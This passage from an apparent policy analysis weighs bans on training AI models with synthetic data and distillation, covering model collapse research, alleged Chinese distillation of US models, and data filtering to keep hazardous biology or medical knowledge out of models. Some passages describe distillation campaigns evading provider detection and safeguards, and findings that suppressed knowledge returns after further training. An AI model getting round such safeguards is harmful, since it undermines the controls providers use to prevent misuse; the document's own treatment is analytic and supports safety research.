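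The real loss would probably be much smaller for a developer that already filters its web pages well. The loss is also uncertain for the largest models. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, far more than any model in these experiments, and Kang and colleagues found signs that larger models tolerate less synthetic data.

A literal ban would also require developers to remove AI text that people have already published from their training data. They could use detectors, which make mistakes, or rely on archives from before 2022, which contain nothing about later events.

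### The end of reinforcement learning

A ban without exemptions would end reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, even if people graded every answer. Developers could still train a model to imitate human solutions or to prefer one human-written answer to another, but they couldn't have it try a problem in several ways and learn which ones worked.

A total ban would badly weaken reasoning models. The Arcee report notes that these models may write tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens before giving an answer. At three-quarters of a word per token, 50,000 tokens is about 37,000 words, and few people would write that much about one mathematics problem, even if they included their failed attempts. Textbook solutions usually leave those attempts out, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at noticing a mistake and starting again.

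Agents have a similar problem. A model that repairs software edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else. A recording of a skilled programmer would show it how to do the job well, but not how to recover from the mistakes it tends to make.

Some of the ability lost under a total ban might survive in another form. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models generate text from a blank start, with no questions, teacher or checker, and then trained the models on that text. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters got better at reasoning, mathematics and code, while training on the same amount of ordinary text didn't produce these gains. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters improved only on comprehension tests and got worse at code. The researchers conclude that this kind of training brings out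 abilities a model already has from pretraining.

They also cite research in which models sampled repeatedly, without further training, nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning. If this holds for large models, a ban would leave much of their reasoning ability in place, but users would need extra computation for every question. This argument is weaker for agents, because success at a long task with tools depends on far more than picking the best of several answers.

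### Paying people for worked solutions

Eight worked solutions for each of Olmo 3's roughly 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts would make about 800,000 solutions. If people wrote them, taking an hour for each and earning $50 an hour, the set would cost $40 million and take 400 person-years of full-time work.

A model's solutions would be far cheaper. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long and the developer keeps one in four, the model has to generate 32 billion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that an earlier project used about 352,000 chip-hours to generate 400 billion tokens with Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly large open-weight model. At that rate, 32 billion tokens would take about 28,000 chip-hours. The prices in the table are assumptions for illustration.

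| Who writes the solutions | Assumed price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | $50 per solution | $40 million |
| A closed model | $20 per million tokens | $640,000 |
| An open-weight model on rented chips | $3 per chip-hour | About $84,000 |

Even if the closed model cost ten times as much, it would still be less than a sixth of the price of people.

The largest companies could easily afford the $40 million for the human version. By the figures that IAPS cites, that is about 0.2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic have spent on computing for research and development since 2024. A university or a small startup couldn't pay it. So a total ban would probably increase the lead of the richest developers, especially since they also own many of the best archives of human text.

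The money wouldn't buy a real substitute either, because reinforcement learning uses new attempts from the current version of the model, which a fixed set of human solutions can't provide. The developer would also have to make sure its workers weren't using chatbots. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) cites evidence that AI text has already appeared in annotations from paid online workers.

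### Safety training

Developers rely on the same methods to make models safer. A literal ban would have ruled out Anthropic's early method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles. Going back to human raters wouldn't solve this, because they would be judging answers that a model wrote, and the developer couldn't train on those either.

Training models to refuse harmful requests is another example. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM turns a written policy into thousands of training examples. A lawyer or manager specifies what a reply may and may not contain, and a model then writes harmful requests and acceptable replies to them. Developers can use these examples to teach a model to refuse, or to train a guardrail, a separate model that screens requests and answers for misuse. The IBM team found that public datasets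 often lacked the examples it needed, and one had fewer than ten on child safety.

People could write these examples instead, but the work would be slow and unpleasant, and they would have to redo much of it whenever the policy changed. IBM's paper shows that human examples are scarce and expensive. It doesn't compare models trained on human examples with models trained on synthetic ones, so it doesn't measure how much less safe a model would be under a ban.

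A literal ban would even hinder its own enforcement, because it would forbid developers to train detectors of AI text, which learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing.

A ban might also make new models less capable, and so less dangerous, as its supporters could argue. But companies would still be selling their current models, which need new safeguards as people find ways around the old ones. Any sensible ban would exempt safety training, but the exemption would be hard to keep narrow because examples that teach a model to follow a safety policy also teach it to follow instructions in general.

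### Privacy and languages with little text

A hospital that can't share its patients' records may be able to share artificial ones with similar patterns. Wu and colleagues note that researchers already use synthetic health records where privacy rules prevent access to the real ones. Momha points out that the EU's AI Act encourages developers of high-risk systems to try detecting and correcting bias with synthetic or anonymised data before they turn to sensitive personal data. A total ban would push these developers back toward the personal data.

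Momha warns that synthetic records can still count as personal data under EU law if there is a reasonable risk that someone could identify the people behind them. But training a model on its own output might protect privacy. When Alemohammad and colleagues did this with models from the Pythia family, the models' ability to recite training text word for word fell by over 95%, while their test scores held steady or improved.

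A total ban could hurt speakers of languages with little written text, because those languages have the least human material for training, but this effect has not been measured. The main pretraining comparisons tested only English. DatologyAI generated about 1 trillion tokens of multilingual text for the Trinity models, whose target languages include Bengali, Hindi and Vietnamese. These languages have many millions of speakers and a lot of text, so they are a poor guide to the effect on Welsh or Quechua. A model that has seen little of a language may also write it badly, in which case training on its text could do more harm than good.

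### What a ban would prevent

In return, a ban might protect developers from model collapse, the loss of quality and diversity over successive models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues explain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 sentences people write, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that none contains the phrase is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn the phrase or pass it on.

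"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" made the idea of model collapse famous in 2024. The researchers fine-tuned a small Meta model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and had it write a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. It started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original at each generation, the damage was minor.

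Developers don't delete their old data every time they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that their language models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when the output was added to it.

They also worked out why for linear regression, a much simpler model. If the data is replaced, each generation adds the same amount of error. If it accumulates, generation number i adds at most 1/i² as much, because the new data is a shrinking share of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total added error stays limited however many generations there are. They also considered a third case, in which the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output.

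| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic dataset | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | About 2.9 | At most 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | About 5.2 | At most 1.6 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. The middle column shows that more synthetic data slows the damage but doesn't stop it.

This experiment also has limits, because its language models had at most 125 million parameters and its "real" text consisted of children's stories written by GPT models. In a test with pictures of faces, the error continued to rise slowly even when the team kept all the data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

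Other researchers have reached much gloomier conclusions. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. This conflicts with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because they asked whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while the proof concerns whether a model keeps improving as it gets more data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, one team called this collapse and another said it showed that collapse had been avoided.

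*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the proposed remedies, including keeping the old data, also rest on simplified models or simulations. The pretraining experiments at Meta are closer to real practice, though they cover only one generation. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rephrased web pages, but AI-written textbooks showed the pattern the theory predicts. The difference makes sense because a rephrased page still takes its subject and most of its facts from a person.

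Loss of variety is a more realistic worry than models that turn to nonsense. When the Hugging Face team had a Qwen model rewrite 10,000 web pages as mathematics problems, 7,619 of the results began exactly the same way. A smaller sample from a second model, SmolLM2, was much more varied. Its solutions were often incomplete, but SmolLM2's data still produced better models than Qwen's. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare data seriously and warn that it could hurt marginalised groups most.

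### Whether filtering would do as well

A developer can protect variety without giving up synthetic data. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) used an AI-text detector to decide which examples to train on more often, and this prevented collapse in both of the small models tested. When the pool of examples was half human and half synthetic, the method produced better models than training on human text alone, as a total ban would require.

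The choice of filter affects how much diversity a model loses. *No Model Required* (2026) tested two filters in repeated fine-tuning. The standard one, which keeps text to which the model assigns a low probability, had no significant effect on diversity. A simpler one, which measures how unpredictable the text is without using any model, clearly helped. Earlier research had found that filtering for acceptable grammar could make collapse worse. Lawmakers who prescribed one method could easily choose the wrong one, so it would be better to require developers to keep human data and test their models for loss of diversity.

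Wu and colleagues' theory suggests what such a requirement should cover. They mapped which models learn from which and showed that a model stays sound if all its sources lead back, directly or indirectly, to something stable such as human data. A student model can therefore learn entirely from a teacher model without collapsing. But a single source that learns only from itself can ruin a model whose other sources are good. They tested this on simple statistical models and small image datasets, so their results give a reason to track where synthetic data comes from rather than a precise standard for language models.

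Developers also have a strong incentive to avoid collapse, since nobody would buy a collapsed model. A total ban would therefore add very little to the protection against collapse that filtering and human data already provide. People who want AI development to slow down might still welcome the loss of reinforcement learning, but a limit on computing power would serve them better because it wouldn't take away the data for safety training.

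### ByteDance's limit on itself

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has reportedly tried a much narrower restriction. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers in 2023 to distil rival models, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, which relays a report by The Information. He is said to have accepted that this would slow the company's progress. Models from several smaller Chinese developers have since overtaken ByteDance's, and Anthropic has accused those developers, but not ByteDance, of distilling Claude.

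This is consistent with distillation giving developers a real advantage, but it is weak evidence of how large that advantage is. The companies differ in their staff, computing power and strategy, any of which could explain part of the gap. The restriction applied to rivals' models, so ByteDance would still have been free to rephrase web pages with its own models and to use reinforcement learning. The restriction is closer to a strict access rule than to a total ban, and ByteDance remained a major developer under it.

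### Which costs remain under narrower rules

The table assumes that neither narrower rule has exemptions, and that the access rule covers breaches of a provider's terms.

| Cost | Total ban | Access rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pretraining | Yes | Hardly any | Hardly any outside listed fields |
| No reinforcement learning on a model's own answers | Yes | No | Only for listed skills |
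| Paying people for worked solutions | Yes | Only where the developer's own models and open-weight ones aren't good enough | Only in listed fields |
| Weaker refusals and misuse classifiers | Yes | Only if they depend on a closed model whose terms forbid the use | Yes, for the listed dangers |
| Less data for privacy and small languages | Yes | Only if a closed model is the only good source | Hardly any |
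| Checking the data | Every document | Accounts, licences and suppliers | Content and test results in listed fields |

An access rule would do little to hinder pretraining because rephrasing doesn't need a powerful model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found almost no benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found none above 8 billion. Developers can download models of that size and use them under the models' licences. The rule would matter more for reasoning and tool use, where a developer may want a teacher model better than any it can download. Some lawful users would also stop out of caution.

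A capability rule would restrict the training of misuse classifiers, a problem that an access rule mostly avoids. Training these classifiers, like training the refusals about nerve agents in the earlier example, requires data on the listed dangers, and a classifier that screens a model's answers needs examples of harmful ones. The rule would need an exemption for this work, but the exemption couldn't be as simple as one for refusals, because anyone who obtained the harmful answers could use them to train a dangerous model. Developers who relied on the exemption should have to store that data securely and use it only for classifiers that they don't release.

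## How much capability models gain from other models' outputs

Restricting distillation is worthwhile only if developers gain a lot from other models' outputs and couldn't easily get the same gains another way. In experiments, models trained on another model's outputs learn narrow skills from very little data, but broad ability is much harder to pass on. There is less evidence about the leading Chinese models, the main concern of the bills in Congress. Anthropic has published how often the developers of those models used Claude, but nobody has published how much the models improved as a result.

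### What students gain in experiments

Early results were poor. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its accuracy. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 150 million tokens instead of 25 million brought essentially no improvement.

DeepSeek got far better results in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, most of which included reasoning from its R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on those examples.

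| Model | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA, a test with four answer choices per question. A small model can probably learn a method for routine problems more easily than store the scientific knowledge GPQA requires.

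Newer experiments show that the gain depends heavily on what the model being trained can already do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the worked steps. On MATH, training on the reasoning raised the score from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but training on final answers alone raised it to 11%.

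*DistillGuard* (2026) tested a stronger student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already scored 68.4% on 500 MATH problems. After training on answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 67.8%. Its programming score fell from 94.5% to 91.5%, and it got slightly better at conversation. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's answers lowered the student's mathematics score to 31.4%. The teacher came from the same model family and was much weaker than the leading models, so a better teacher might have helped more.

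Even with a good teacher model, distillation mostly makes a small student model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts, on students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Every student became more accurate on a single attempt, but none exceeded the accuracy it could reach before distillation when allowed many attempts. Problems that the students had never solved before distillation made up 23% to 60% of the tests but contributed at most an eighth of the gain.

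The student's size also limits how much it gains. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a model between 3 and 85 times per problem. More calls nearly always improved the teacher, but brought no clear benefit to a student with 1.7 billion parameters. That student stopped improving after two passes through the data, and no change to the training recipe closed the gap. A student with 4 billion parameters, however, outperformed the teacher.

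Narrow skills are much easier to transfer. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) found that most of the improvement in small models' summaries came from the first 10 training documents, and that using 100 or 1,000 added little. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five frontier models scored sentences in 10,000 documents by how much attention readers would give them. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on these scores retained about 90% of the five models' combined skill, while one with 150 million retained 63%.

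*StepGap* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter student model trained on a teacher model's answers to spot missing evidence in step-by-step answers. The student reached 87% of its teacher's score. Training took two hours on one chip, and the teacher's answers cost $8. The researchers then used the student to grade another model during reinforcement learning. That model improved by 1.7 points, compared with 3.3 points when the teacher graded it. So a student that nearly matches its teacher on a test may be only about half as useful in practice.

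### Learning from a teacher or from practice

The developers of leading models also use reinforcement learning, so a teacher model's value to them depends on how much it adds to that training. Research on this conflicts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that small student models usually gained more in mathematics from their own reinforcement learning than from distillation, and gained most from distillation followed by reinforcement learning. But *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which distilling a large model's reasoning was cheaper and notably more effective for small models than reinforcement learning.

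The conflict may arise partly because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Under Olmo 3's method, if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts would succeed.

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in eight |
|---|---|
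| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 50 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |

If distillation raised a student's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, its test score would hardly change, but it would have something to learn from about 19 times as often during later reinforcement learning. Experiments that test students immediately after distillation miss this benefit. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the students went on to solve previously unsolved problems in 0.2% to 18% of attempts, and the higher rates would give reinforcement learning many successes to learn from.

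*NaturalThoughts* (2025) makes a similar argument, citing research suggesting that reinforcement learning alone doesn't expand a student model's basic repertoire of reasoning, while a teacher model's worked reasoning can add new elements for the student to explore later. In the paper's own experiments, difficult problems with long and varied reasoning were the most effective training examples.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the US AI company Zyphra, agrees that data from a teacher model gives a model a good start, but argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that developers can do without it. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, which worked but was less efficient. A developer can also have its model attempt each problem many times, train it on the correct attempts and repeat. Millidge thinks developers are usually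 held back by a lack of good practice environments and reliable graders, which they have to build themselves. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so he isn't a neutral observer.

The best overall estimate, from Epoch AI, is that distillation may let a developer reach broad, near-frontier ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The evidence for this is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so the sixfold reduction is an upper bound on its contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the small models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

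Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the computing a developer needed fivefold, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a twofold one. The actual benefit would be smaller, because US companies also save computing power by distilling their own models.

### Anthropic's two counts

Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but published no tests comparing models trained with and without the extracted data.

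Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers.

| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
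| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They also aren't counts of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say exactly what share.

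Anthropic also reports that in its own research, distillation gave models "significant uplift" in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The company gives no scores, model sizes or numbers of examples for what would otherwise be the most relevant experiment. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and has lobbied for tighter chip controls. Outsiders can't check its logs, and the accused companies haven't published a list of their training data.

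### Small for pretraining, large for post-training

The February total of 16 million exchanges is small compared with a pretraining set. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, they would add up to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token set. But the total is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs.

The comparison with R1's students matters more because developers use this data mainly in post-training. Another 0.2% of ordinary text would make almost no difference to pretraining, but a fairly small set of good demonstrations can greatly change how a model uses what it already knows, as it did for R1's students. For instance, a model can learn to plan a long programming task or check its own work. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has only 2.3 million examples.

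The assumption of 2,000 tokens may be too low, since a programming session can be very long. Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of 15 trillion pretraining tokens | Multiple of the R1 set's roughly 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2% | 8 |
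| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.1% | 40 |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 2.7% | 100 |

These multiples overstate the effect on any one model. Three companies collected the data separately, so compared with the R1 set, DeepSeek had less than a fifth as many examples, Moonshot about 4 times as many and MiniMax about 16 times as many. The R1 examples were also a finished training set, while Anthropic counted every exchange. If MiniMax kept one exchange in five, it would have had about 2.6 million examples, close to the size of Olmo 3's set. The experiment with legal summaries also shows that gains don't grow in proportion to the amount of data.

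Lambert reached a similar conclusion. He thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely affect its next model, but that the data MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve their post-training. Even so, he didn't think distillation was crucial to these companies' abilities. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly make the student model worse, so turning the data into a better model takes considerable skill.

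### The US agencies and Kimi K3

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went much further in a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's counts cover only Claude, so they probably miss a large part of this activity.

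The agencies link specific models to the US models whose outputs they say were used to train them. They write that distillation contributed to the training of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and that DeepSeek's widely cited figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But many of the US models listed for DeepSeek, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could only have helped train later versions. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns and say only that it was likely aware of them.

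The advisory describes in detail what the companies took but doesn't establish how much their models improved. A claim that distillation is the "core" of a strategy needs evidence about the rest of the strategy, such as how well the same models would have done without distillation. The agencies may have such evidence in classified form, but they haven't published it.

The accusation about Kimi K3 has the same problem. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and said the company had built a platform to switch between access methods and avoid detection. According to Johnson, he didn't explain how the government knew this. The September advisory repeats the charge and names Claude Fable 5 as a source of data for K3.

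There are two reasons to doubt that K3 gained much from Fable 5's outputs. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 came out too late for training on its outputs to have had much effect on K3. Anthropic's September report, which describes Moonshot's use of Claude at length, also doesn't mention Moonshot distilling Fable. The only Fable case it describes is Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's cyber skills, which Zhipu abandoned because of Anthropic's safeguards.

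Neither point disproves the accusation. Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller that Anthropic hadn't linked to it, and a short fine-tuning run near the end of K3's development would take only weeks. But such a run couldn't account for most of the abilities of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Even if Kratsios is right about what Moonshot did, K3 may have gained little from Fable and much more from earlier models.

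### What Reuters found in China

Reuters has provided evidence that relies less on US companies and officials. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models.

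A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. A developer pays for the answer to a hard problem once, then keeps it as training data. This fits Epoch AI's view that distillation saves computing power. The documents are good evidence that Chinese developers routinely distil US models, but the research projects are mostly small and don't show how much the companies' best models gained.

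The closest thing to a test of how much distillation matters is a delay at Z.AI, a company accused of relying on US models. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but didn't. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If distillation made little difference, US companies' better safeguards shouldn't have caused a delay.

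This is only a partial natural experiment. It rests on one anonymous source, who described the safeguards as one cause among others, and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to Reuters. New US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on November 19 and could push the launch into 2027, so any further delay will be hard to attribute. Z.AI was evidently still able to make progress. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and which the company said matched models with 2 to 3 trillion.

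A delay also shows only the immediate effect of suddenly losing data a company was counting on, not how the company would do after a year of developing alternatives. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could double from six months to a year or longer, but only if it lost access to overseas computing power. The expected delay is therefore evidence about the importance of chips rather than distillation.

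### Other explanations for China's progress

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says Chinese developers have world-class talent but have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in export controls.

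Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes, but that distillation is unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call distillation's influence plausibly significant. They also list smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments among the ways Chinese developers benefit from US work, which makes the effect of distillation hard to isolate.

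Some arguments that distillation matters little are also weak. In July Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek had one of China's strongest models despite having far fewer exchanges with Claude than MiniMax or Moonshot. Anthropic has since counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks, and the agencies say the company distilled other US models as well. However, data DeepSeek collected in July can't have improved models it had already released.

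A better argument is that some Chinese models have abilities they are unlikely to have gained from copying alone. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that Kratsios's claim that the copies perform worse is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A model trained on another model's outputs can outperform it, but only with further training or other data.

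Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He says a developer typically fine-tunes a model on about a million prompts with high-quality answers, and that most of the work comes after that. He thinks distilling from a frontier model helps most in a field that is new to the developer, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead.

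The value of a restriction therefore depends on what else a developer could use. A Chinese developer that lost access to Claude could turn to an open-weight teacher. Lambert reports that the Olmo team and others have struggled to get better results from the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. The developer could also pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which Millidge notes US companies already do. He says China has many people who could do this work, but thinks developers prefer distillation because it is vastly cheaper for much the same quality.

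Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study how much distillation adds and whether existing open-weight models could provide the same gains. The center could start with three copies of one open-weight model. It would train the first on a closed US model's answers, the second on an open-weight model's answers and the third on neither, then give all three the same reinforcement learning. The difference between the first two would be a fair estimate of how much capability a developer would lose if a rule cut off its access to closed US models but it could still download open-weight models and train on their answers.

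## Whether a prohibited capability can be separated from permitted data

A capability rule assumes that a model won't gain a listed ability if developers keep the listed material out of its training data. Experiments suggest that this is roughly true for specialised scientific knowledge. It is much less likely to be true for computer security, where the dangerous skill builds on ordinary programming. It is sometimes false for a model's tendencies, which can pass to another model through unrelated text.

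### Filtering biology out of a model

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stayed in. The rest could go to a small classifier that had learned to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

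In the strictest version, the team removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. With the classifier, the midtraining share fell to 5%, because the classifier labeled almost half of the caught documents harmless. A blocklist alone could remove about 1.3 trillion tokens from a 15-trillion-token set, so a legal standard for large developers would probably need both the blocklist and the classifier.

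The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could get right from the answer choices alone. The team also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training. The filter did not appear to lower overall performance on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

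O'Brien and colleagues found that suppressed knowledge tended to come back when they trained the models further, even on unrelated text. The effect of filtering was more than ten times as durable, though they add that this is still not very durable in absolute terms. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that harmless data can support a harmful task, and that missing information may not be the only reason filtering lasts longer.

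The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed, although its user could usually find the same pages without the agent. For a closed model, this ability to use supplied information can be an advantage, because the provider could connect the model to a sensitive database only for users it trusts.

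The team also had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with false information, hoping that training on wrong facts would make the filtered models even less knowledgeable. Training on these AI-generated documents often raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess. A content trigger that covered only accurate information would have allowed these documents, and on a badly designed test of the finished model, better guessing would have looked like dangerous knowledge.

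These are good results for a capability rule, but the models were far smaller and weaker than today's leading ones. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

### How much a more precise filter saves

A filter that removes whole documents misses a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document, and it throws away everything around the passages it catches. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. They therefore built a filter that labels individual tokens. They used it to remove medical knowledge instead of weapons knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

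The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had used 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use on much larger ones.

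Token filtering also made the model easier to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. A developer that followed a crude legal standard could end up with a less useful product that wasn't much safer.

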